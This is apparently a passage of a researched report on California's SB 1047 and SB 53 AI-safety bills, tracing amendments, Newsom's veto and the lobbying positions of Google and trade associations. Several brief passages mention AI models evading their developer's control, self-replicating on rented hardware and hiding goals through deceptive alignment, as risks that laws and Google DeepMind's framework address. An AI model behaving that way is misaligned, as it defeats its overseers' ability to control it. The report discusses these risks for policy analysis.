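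The table below compares the June text with the final text, as summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), so it includes any July changes as well as the August ones.

| Subject | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | The Government Operations Agency updates the definition of a covered model, with the board's approval; the Attorney General receives the developers' reports |
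| Proof of compliance | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy sent to the Division | Developer keeps it and gives the Attorney General access |
| Ban on risky models | Covers release and commercial or public use | Also covers internal use, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance |
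| Full shutdown | Required | Required |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Required |

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also replaced the June requirement of "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. Courts have long applied reasonable care in negligence cases, so a developer's lawyers would have had a better idea of what it meant. Fine-tuning an existing model now created a new covered model only if it also cost more than $10 million, which protected smaller companies that adapt other people's models.

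These changes partly met the complaint about innovation. Developers faced a more familiar standard and no threat of perjury charges, and the Frontier Model Division was gone, although the new board remained. But audits would begin two years earlier, and the ban on risky models now covered a company's internal work. The bill also kept the weakest part of the June text, which made the original developer responsible for small amounts of fine-tuning by others.

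The amendments did not address Google's complaint about known risks. The bill still focused on critical harm, and Wiener could hardly have changed that without writing a different bill. Google had also complained about the bill's effect on California's standing among jurisdictions, and the amended version would still have required the company to check its cloud customers and be able to shut a model down.

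Google's position does not seem to have moved, since its response to the veto suggests that Wiener had not made the changes it wanted.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticized the bill for judging models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, applying the same strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

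Newsom's concern about high-risk uses is close to Friend's complaint about known harms, and like Google, he worried about holding back innovation. But a bill that met his point about smaller models might have covered more of Google's models. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state might be justified in regulating alone if Congress did nothing. He therefore rejected the industry's argument against a patchwork of state laws, even though he gave it the veto it wanted.

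Google's letter should not be credited with Newsom's veto, because he had warned about over-regulation in May, before Friend wrote to his staff. By September he had also heard similar objections from many other people, including Democratic members of Congress who urged him to veto the bill.

Google publicly thanked Newsom after the veto, which suggests that the August amendments had not satisfied the company. It is unclear from the statement whether Google had asked him for a veto, a request that would have gone further than a position of "oppose unless amended".

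Not everyone at Google agreed with its position. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of several AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* lists Google among those companies. The signatories acted as individuals, not on Google's behalf. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google the year before, also supported the bill.

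## What did the trade associations argue against SB 1047?

The associations argued that SB 1047 regulated AI models when it should have regulated harmful uses of them, and that it held developers responsible for things they could not control. Several Google-funded associations opposed the bill outright from March 2024, about three months before Google registered its softer position of "oppose unless amended". By early September, most of them had asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

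### The letters and their signatories

CalChamber led the largest coalition. Its policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed the March, May and September letters for the whole group, and the letters shared much of their text. Chamber of Progress (2024) had already written to the Senate Judiciary Committee on its own. NetChoice signed a separate joint letter, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to August 27, the day before the Assembly passed the bill.

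| Date in 2024 | Sent to | Request | Signatories that Google pays | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Senate Judiciary | Oppose | Chamber of Progress | None |
| 26 March | Senate Judiciary | Oppose | CalChamber, CCIA, SIIA, TechNet | Association of National Advertisers, California Manufacturers and Technology Association, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association |
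| 8 May | Senate Appropriations | Oppose | CalChamber, CCIA, SIIA, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechNet | The four above and the California Land Title Association |
| 22 August | Governor | Veto | US Chamber of Commerce | None |
| Late August | Assembly members | Vote no | CalChamber | Organizations shown by logo |
| 27 August | Governor | Veto | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, R Street Institute, TechFreedom |
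| 30 August | Governor | Veto | CTA, SIIA | None |
| 6 September | Governor | Veto | CalChamber, CCIA, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechNet | Association of National Advertisers, California Land Title Association, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association, Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, National Association of Women Business Owners (California), National Venture Capital Association, San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, Tech San Diego, Technology Councils of North America |

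The fourth column counts only associations whose funding by Google is described above, so the count is a minimum. For most of them, the evidence is Google's 2025 list, so the count doesn't prove that each association was receiving Google's money when it signed.

SIIA did not sign the September letter, but it had sent a veto request with CTA a week earlier. Before joining the coalition, the National Venture Capital Association told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a separate letter that the bill could stifle innovation and weaken America's lead in AI (NVCA, 2024).

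### Did the coalition's demands change?

The coalition's position grew firmer as the bill changed. In the March letter (CCIA, 2024), the signatories opposed the bill and named no amendments that would end their opposition. They wanted California to wait to consider safety protocols until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had finished its work, and then to tie any protocols to the institute's standards.

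The coalition also listed many faults in the bill's drafting. One concerned the "positive safety determination", a finding, made before training began, that a model would not have a hazardous capability. The coalition called this a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model without training it and could not train it without the determination. It argued that the bill would therefore stop developers from training frontier models "altogether".

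The coalition's next letter undermined that claim. Wiener had replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption" on 30 April. In its May letter, published by SIIA (2024), the coalition dismissed the change as "a distinction without a difference". The coalition explained that a developer who could not make the old determination had to meet further requirements, such as being able to shut the model down. By that account, the developer could still have trained the model, but under heavier duties.

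Other April amendments changed the bill, though not always in the coalition's favor. The Attorney General could now choose whether to sue, but courts could award punitive damages. Developers had to let employees report violations anonymously and send them monthly updates, with no stated end date. The coalition concluded that none of the changes met its concerns and that some made the bill worse. It also asked that NIST and international standards prevail over those of the proposed Frontier Model Division, and that developers keep sensitive safety documents instead of filing them with the state.

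By late August the Legislature had removed the limited duty exemption, the perjury clause and the Division, and had largely met the request about safety documents. In its *Floor Alert*, a one-sided briefing for Assembly members before their vote, CalChamber acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training but said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) gave the amendments more credit, writing that the bill had gained flexibility and clarity, although they still objected to its basic construction.

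If no amendment could have fixed the bill, a legislator who addressed all of the coalition's drafting complaints from March and May would have been wrong to expect its support, or even its neutrality. The coalition had not promised to drop its opposition if those complaints were resolved.

In the September veto request, CalChamber (2024) and its allies said they would instead support an executive order, or a bill the following year, that might build on new standards from the AI Safety Institute.

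### What the associations told the hearings

CalChamber provided the main trade association witness at both Assembly hearings. CCIA, TechNet, CTA and Chamber of Progress registered their opposition on 18 June and 2 July without giving detailed testimony.

Daylami testified in June, before she had finished reviewing the committee's amendments. She said they were the most substantial so far and made the requirements more straightforward, but did very little about uncertainty, liability or the burden on innovation. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act objected to a bill that she thought demanded much less. Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the two, but that others had told her the bill went further in some respects. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories later made the same claim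 to Newsom without naming the provisions.

Bauer-Kahan also asked which enforceable federal rule the bill would contradict. Daylami did not name one. She said CalChamber wanted to see what federal agencies produced before deciding whether the state should add to it.

### Regulating uses instead of models

The associations argued that the law should target people who misuse AI, or particular high-risk applications of it, rather than model development. They reasoned that much of the danger depends on the user and the setting, since the same general-purpose model can help one person write a school essay and another plan a fraud. A rule about the model would burden the harmless uses along with the harmful ones. The coalition made this argument in its March letter, and the joint letter that NetChoice signed called the focus on model development the bill's "fundamental problem".

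The coalition also argued that size was a poor measure of risk, as Newsom did in his veto message. The March version of the bill covered some models below its computing threshold because they performed as well as those above it, and the coalition complained that nobody could tell which models those were. After that clause was removed, the floor alert complained that the bill used computing power and cost "rather than capability". One can favor a capability test and still think the March one was badly drafted, but the coalition never proposed a better one.

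Punishing misuse also works badly for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Another penalty is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing, and few individuals could pay for $500 million of damage. If a model caused the harm while acting autonomously, there might be no malicious user to punish. Wiener agreed that the law should also cover uses, but he wanted duties at every stage. CalMatters reported that he compared models to planes at the July hearing, saying that a pilot who deliberately crashes one is responsible but the manufacturer must still design it to reduce risk.

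The associations' record on other bills also weakens their case. AB 2930, on automated decisions, regulated a use of AI, yet CCIA's *California Capitol Closeout* (2024) reported that it met considerable resistance across several industries because of its broad scope. CalChamber's coalition against AB 1018 made a similar complaint in 2025. The associations could oppose a broad bill and still want a narrow one, and the joint letter said that the Legislature was advancing several bills against bad actors. Still, a legislator could fairly have asked CalChamber which rules on high-risk uses it would accept.

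### Could developers guarantee safety?

This objection was strong against the March text. A developer seeking a positive safety determination had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, even after other people had modified it. The developer had to do this before training and certify the result under penalty of perjury. In its own March letter, Chamber of Progress called the determination "effectively impossible", which was a fair description for a model with unknown abilities.

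CalChamber kept arguing that SB 1047 required guarantees after the text had changed. Laura Bennett, its witness at the July hearing, said the bill made developers guarantee that they could prevent certain harms. Wiener called this "simply untrue". Neither "reasonable assurance" in the June text nor "reasonable care" in the final one amounted to a guarantee, but the coalition still told Newsom in September that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

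SIIA (2024) and CTA wrote that SB 1047 assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse and error in frontier models, and that no such standards existed. Without them, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still not know how a regulator would judge its tests. This was a better version of the argument than the one that depended on the word "guarantee".

Chris Painter testified at the June hearing as policy director of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no position on legislation. According to CalMatters' transcript, he estimated that testing a current model for the hazardous capabilities in the bill took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions. That would be less than 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

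Painter's estimate makes it hard to call the testing impossible or ruinous. It does not fully rebut SIIA and CTA's objections, because he was describing early evidence that a model lacked a capability. If a model had the capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards worked, which is harder. Painter also said that testing methods were still emerging and varied between companies.

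### Liability regardless of fault

Bennett asked legislators to imagine a law requiring the designer of a powerful engine to certify that nobody could use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The law would then hold the designer automatically liable for harm from the car, even if the engine had no defect. CalChamber reused this analogy in the floor alert and the September letter.

The September letter described the bill's liability as "regardless of culpability", which was wrong about the final version sent to Newsom. Under that version, a developer who took reasonable care would have complied even if harm followed. Wiener had told the June hearing that he had refused to include strict liability, which applies even to someone who behaved reasonably. The joint letter had correctly described the reasonable-care standard to Newsom ten days before the September letter.

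The coalition had a stronger point about the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuned copies. It gave the example of a third party training a model further on weapons data that the original developer had not used.

The September letter also asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out a mass-casualty attack by someone else. Courts normally consider how likely a harm was, how bad it would be and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. When the harm is thousands of deaths, taking even a small risk may look careless in hindsight. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised a developer to treat "reasonable care" as almost a guarantee. The bill covered only unreasonable risks and excluded harm from public information. These limits would have reduced the problem, but no court had the chance to decide by how much.

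### Open-source developers and startups

The coalition argued in March that duties to shut a model down, report safety incidents and answer for later uses were incompatible with publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and the developer can't monitor every copy or recall them.

The June amendments addressed part of this by limiting the shutdown requirement to models that the developer still controlled. Bauer-Kahan said she made the change because of concerns from open-source developers. Under the final bill, developers were still responsible for copies of their covered models that others had spent less than $10 million modifying. If a stranger had spent $50,000 removing the safeguards from a covered model published by Larkspur AI, the invented developer, Larkspur would still have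 been responsible for that copy.

The floor alert's claim that the bill would stop developers from open-sourcing large models therefore had some basis. The bill would have most discouraged the release of models with dangerous capabilities, since releasing a harmless one would create little risk of a critical harm. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to discourage the release of dangerous models.

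Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, testified beside Bennett in July. He said that three of the six best open models were already Chinese, and he predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open models from overseas within a year, probably from China. His figures showed that developers had alternatives, but not that SB 1047 would make them switch. The bill was vetoed, so his prediction was never tested.

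The trade associations' argument about startups relied mostly on indirect harm. CalChamber's other witness in June, who ran a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current model. The witness worried that the company might one day spend $100 million on training, and that it would be hurt sooner if larger developers withdrew the models that small companies build on.

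The March text threatened startups more directly, because its clause on similar performance could have covered cheaper models as technology improved. Chamber of Progress also argued at the time that the bill would help the largest companies and hurt new competitors by favoring models derived from existing ones. By June, Wiener had restricted the bill to models that cost over $100 million to train, so few startups would have faced its main duties. Their remaining worry was that the bill would discourage large developers, which depended on the arguments about liability.

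### Shutdown and customer checks

Daylami told the June hearing that the shutdown duty was still too broad, even after the committee clarified it, because it could extend to harmless products that used a dangerous model. A hospital and a criminal might use the same system, and a full shutdown would cut off both. But the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, not to do so after every problem, and each developer would have stated in its safety protocol when it would shut one down.

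The coalition also raised two practical objections to checks on customers of large computing clusters, both of which better drafting could have met. In March it pointed out that several companies could be said to "operate" the same cluster, such as the hardware owner and the software owner. In May it added that federal agencies were developing their own customer checks under a presidential executive order, so cloud companies might have to follow two sets of rules.

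By September the coalition was calling the checks "industry-killing" and warning that they would violate customers' privacy. This is hard to believe, because the duties applied to customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, which by then meant a project costing more than $100 million. A seller would normally know who was buying that much. The coalition's better argument was that some foreign customers might choose a provider outside the United States to avoid the questions and the risk of a shutdown, which would matter to Google because it sells cloud computing.

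### Were the threats "science fiction fantasies"?

The associations' claims about the threats varied in strength. In September the coalition told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". The joint letter called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing a general-purpose model. Chamber of Progress went furthest, saying in its March letter that some of the imagined threats had no basis in reality. In its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, policy director Todd O'Boyle accused the Legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". He said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world.

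The coalition's claim was reasonable in September 2024. Even Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, said that existing models did not pose these risks, although the next generation might. The disagreement was about when to act. Stoica wanted the state to fund research and develop credible tests first, and noted that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died before the government regulated car safety in the 1960s. The lack of an imminent threat is a good reason to wait only if legislators can recognize the danger and pass a law before it arrives.

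O'Boyle's claim is much weaker, and the coalition's letters do not support it. In March the coalition wrote of "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". In September it warned Newsom that the bill would leave critical harms from cheaper models unchecked, and that California would need AI to defend itself against dangerous models built elsewhere. Chamber of Progress did not sign those letters, so it did not contradict itself. But CalChamber's members evidently thought the dangers were real enough to use as an argument against the bill. The joint letter cited research that models like ChatGPT could not acquire new skills independently, which is little evidence about whether a person could use one to help build a weapon.

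Google's AI laboratory was planning for similar dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set warning levels for models that could help an amateur develop a known biological threat, help an amateur disrupt critical infrastructure, or acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. These resemble the weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous harms in SB 1047. The framework also covered abilities that a model could gain through reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning, which the coalition thought it unfair to expect developers to account for. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause its development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols. The company agreed with the associations on two points. It described the underlying science as young, and it expected to have the framework running well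 before the risks materialized. The framework suggests that the company took these risks seriously, but because it was voluntary, the company could follow it and still oppose a law about the same risks.

Google DeepMind has since widened the framework. Version 1.0 left misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people, to future work. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and large-scale manipulation, and adds a lower tier of warning levels for significant but not severe harm. It gives the company more room for judgment in some respects, such as allowing it to accept more risk from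 misuse if comparable public models have weak safeguards. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework says that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, which is close to Kagan's argument for making them law.

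## What did Google and the associations do about SB 53?

Google does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. Legislative staff did not list the company among the bill's supporters or opponents in September 2025, and reporters who collected companies' reactions to the signing quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Several Google-funded associations opposed the bill. All of them had asked for a veto of SB 1047 the year before, but this time some wanted amendments, and the Legislature made some of those changes before passing the bill.

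### What the law requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most capable models. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, published its final report in June 2025. The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Wiener's office then changed the bill to follow the report more closely, so the Senate's May vote was on an earlier version.

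SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" in their analysis of the final text for a hearing on 11 September. The bill applies to "frontier developers", anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

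A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, secures unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators, and then follow that framework;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
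- report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- protect employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a shorter transparency report. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

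SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

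The main difference from SB 1047 is that SB 53 sets no safety standard for models to meet. It drops SB 1047's requirements for reasonable care, annual audits, a shutdown capability and checks on cloud customers, and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A developer could comply with SB 53's framework requirement by writing an undemanding framework and following it, while a developer that made stronger promises would take on more legal risk.

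SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. Larkspur AI, the invented developer, could have faced up to $20 million for a first violation of SB 1047. If Larkspur is a large frontier developer, it faces at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for that category.

### From July to September

On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter by adding annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. To spare startups, it limited the bill to developers with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Bloomberg Law's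 *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that members approved the stronger bill despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, dates its removal to the week before. Further amendments followed on 5 September, and the committee's staff wrote that the changes narrowing the bill since July were meant to address opponents' concerns.

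| Subject | July, after the committee's amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Threshold for catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |
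| Stolen model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Changes to the bill's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Only the lower threshold for deaths and injuries made the bill broader. Losing the audits probably mattered most, because nobody outside the company would now routinely check whether it was following its framework. Transformer expected enforcement to depend on whistleblowers and incident reports. Yet the bill no longer protected whistleblowers who were outside auditors or testers, and it required fewer incident reports. If a foreign government stole Larkspur's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkspur would not have to report the theft.

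A company may use a powerful model internally long before it sells access to anyone, and the committee's staff thought the most serious risks might appear at that stage. The July text would have let the public read the developer's assessments of those risks, but under the final text OES receives only summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

### How the associations lined up

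The positions below come from the committee's list of 11 September.

| Organization | Position on SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose |
| CTA | Oppose |
| CalChamber | Oppose unless amended |
| CCIA | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended |
| NetChoice | Not listed |
| SIIA | Not listed |
| Google | Not listed |

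CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took a softer position on SB 53 than on SB 1047, at least formally, and they thanked Wiener for recent improvements in a joint letter to him. The committee's staff warned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

The Senate's list, from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), was different. It put CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet under plain "opposition" and left out Chamber of Progress, one of the firmest opponents, though it quoted that group's letter against the bill at length.

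On 12 August, before SB 53 had passed, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form. CTA credited Wiener with "meaningful engagement with industry" but said the bill had moved in the wrong direction by adding audits. Legislators removed the audits within weeks, so the letter is not good evidence that CTA wanted a veto of the final text. But CTA was still on the opposition list in September, and it had also argued that AI models should be regulated federally, an objection that no amendment to a state bill could have fully met.

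CTA also complained that the bill measured computing power by its cost, but the July text measured it in operations. The only dollar figure in that text's test for a large developer was $100 million in revenue. Chamber of Progress made a similar mistake in the letter that the Senate's analysts quoted. It attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final text did not have. The letter was probably about an earlier version.

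Some of Chamber of Progress's objections did apply to the final text. It argued that "evading control" was too abstract to be a legal category, and that a developer could give away sensitive information by explaining why it had redacted part of a report. The first objection has some merit, since the law names no technical test for when a model has escaped control. The second is weaker because a developer can leave out of its explanation anything the redaction is meant to protect, such as details of a vulnerability.

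CCIA's final position is less clear. Lima-Strong reported that both CCIA and Chamber of Progress had asked Newsom to veto SB 53. But CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), issued on 15 September after the bill passed, criticized SB 53 without asking for a veto. CCIA may have made the request in a separate letter. On 13 October, two weeks after the signing, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and AB 853, a bill about labeling AI-generated content. It requested vetoes only for two bills that Newsom had not yet decided on.

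The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had registered its opposition to SB 53 but was milder after Newsom signed it. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the group's chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, did not repeat the case against the bill and promised to keep working with the governor and legislators so that new laws did not place undue burdens on innovative companies.

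### Which changes did they get?

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet set out in their joint letter the changes they still wanted after the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September without amending it again, so the associations got none of those changes. Earlier amendments had partly met some of their requests.

| Change sought | Who asked for it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
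| No third-party audits | CTA | Met |
| A narrower definition of catastrophic risk | CTA, Chamber of Progress | Partly met: new exclusions, but a lower threshold for deaths and injuries |
| Less detail in published documents | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Partly met |
| Duties based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Not met |
| No duties for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Not met |
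| No need to justify redactions | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Not met |
| Reliance on existing whistleblower law | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Not met, although the bill stopped covering contractors |
| A flexible deadline for incident reports | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Partly met: developers can amend a report later |
| Smaller penalties for technical errors | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Partly met: lower maximum, with the amount depending on severity |
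| 60 days to correct a violation | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Not met |
| Federal instead of state rules | CTA | Not met, although OES can accept equivalent federal rules |

**Developer size.** The three associations objected that the bill singled out large companies when small ones could also build dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But the associations exaggerated when they wrote that the bill covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. A small company that trained a dangerous model using less computing power than the law's threshold would be exempt even without the revenue test.

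This objection is also somewhat at odds with the associations' warnings that SB 1047 would hurt startups, although CalChamber and its allies had raised the danger of small models then too. The associations may have pressed the point partly because extending the heavier duties to small developers would have imposed costs on those developers as well as on the associations' largest members.

The associations wanted the law to say that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that outsiders have substantially modified. This argument had been much stronger against SB 1047, because SB 53 mainly requires a developer to describe its own practices and report incidents. A developer could still reasonably wonder whether it has to report harm from an altered copy that it no longer controls. The bill's supporters could have added a sentence to clarify this without giving up much.

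The letter's weakest argument was about whistleblowers. The associations said existing law already protected employees who reported unsafe working conditions or illegal acts. But an engineer who discovers that a model could help someone build a biological weapon has not necessarily found either. The working group had made this point in its report, noting that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The associations' objection to the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was stronger, because researchers working on unfamiliar systems could interpret it in different ways.

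The associations called it unnecessary to send OES internal risk summaries every three months and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information. The law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule and requires OES to limit access to officials with a specific need to know. OES could still suffer a breach, but the July text would have had developers publish the full assessments on their websites, with redactions allowed.

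**Penalties.** The associations also described the law as imposing a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. That is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. Their request for 60 days to correct mistakes was reasonable for a late or incomplete document, but they did not limit it to minor errors. It would have been harder to justify for a company that had hidden an incident or ignored its own framework.

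### What did NetChoice do?

NetChoice had asked for a veto of SB 1047, but neither house listed it as an opponent of SB 53 in September. In a letter to Newsom dated 29 September, NetChoice asked him to veto five other bills and did not mention SB 53 (Lilly, 2025). Those bills concerned warning labels on social media, age signals from app stores, platforms' liability for speech linked to hate crimes, children's use of chatbots, and automated decisions at work.

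Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that NetChoice sent the letter on the day Newsom signed SB 53. That may explain why the letter omitted the bill, since there was no point in asking Newsom to veto a bill he had just signed. But Lilly's letter argues about individual bills for five pages, and he probably did not write it in a few hours. He also reminded Newsom of the SB 1047 veto and said that two of the new AI bills, AB 1064 on children's chatbots and SB 7 on automated decisions at work, were "more of the same", although SB 53 was the direct successor to SB 1047.

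The most likely explanation is that SB 53 was not a priority for NetChoice. Most of Lilly's letter is about the First Amendment, and SB 53 does not regulate what users can say or read online. But NetChoice never registered support for the bill, and it may have objected in a meeting or in a letter that staff did not list.

### Google's silence

Google was absent from the SB 53 lists, although it had registered a position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 a year earlier. The Assembly committee did list another AI developer, Anthropic, as a supporter of SB 53.

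The press coverage doesn't give Google's view either. Lima-Strong described how Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reacted to the signing, and KQED quoted Anthropic and Meta. Meta had also commented to Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Zeff and Transformer both named Google as a company that the bill would cover, but neither reported its position. Google may have declined to comment, or the reporters may not have asked.

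None of this makes Google neutral, because organizations can register "neutral" as a position. A company that registers nothing has made no commitment and can still object in private.

Some companies evidently did object in private. Transformer heard that the industry was arguing against SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office, with complaints about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Wiener told Zeff that he had spoken to large AI labs that did not support the bill but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047. Google and OpenAI would both fit that description, but Wiener did not name any labs. Even a Google lobbying report that listed SB 53 would not show what the company wanted.

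Google also had less reason to fight SB 53. Transformer noted that most of the covered companies already published safety policies and model cards, although inconsistently. Most had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. Google had published its own framework since 2024, so the main new burden was that the state could now penalize it for not following that framework. That could equally explain a decision to stay quiet or to ask privately for small changes.

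### Google under the law since January 2026

SB 53's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), which advised companies to first work out whether the law applied to them. It almost certainly applies to Google, because Alphabet's revenue is far above the law's threshold and the Assembly committee's staff had used Gemini 2.0 as an example of a frontier model.

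Google DeepMind's public Frontier Safety Framework sets out warning levels and safeguards, two of the main subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. This is good evidence that Google is meeting the duty to publish, but weaker evidence that it complies with the whole law. Google also has to explain how it responds to incidents, governs the process internally and manages risks from its own use of its models. It must then follow what it has published, and an outsider cannot check that by reading the document.

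The outside assessment criticized the framework for its limited external accountability, but that does not show a violation either. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but does not require a minimum level of third-party assessment. Starting in 2030, the audits proposed in July would have addressed some of this criticism.

Much of the other evidence will stay confidential. Google sends its incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to OES, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymized, so readers may not be able to tell whether any of the incidents involved Gemini.

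It is unconfirmed whether California has taken any action against Google under SB 53. A penalty case would be easier to see than an informal inquiry, because the Attorney General would have to sue Google, while an inquiry might leave no public record.

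## Did Google support the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws?

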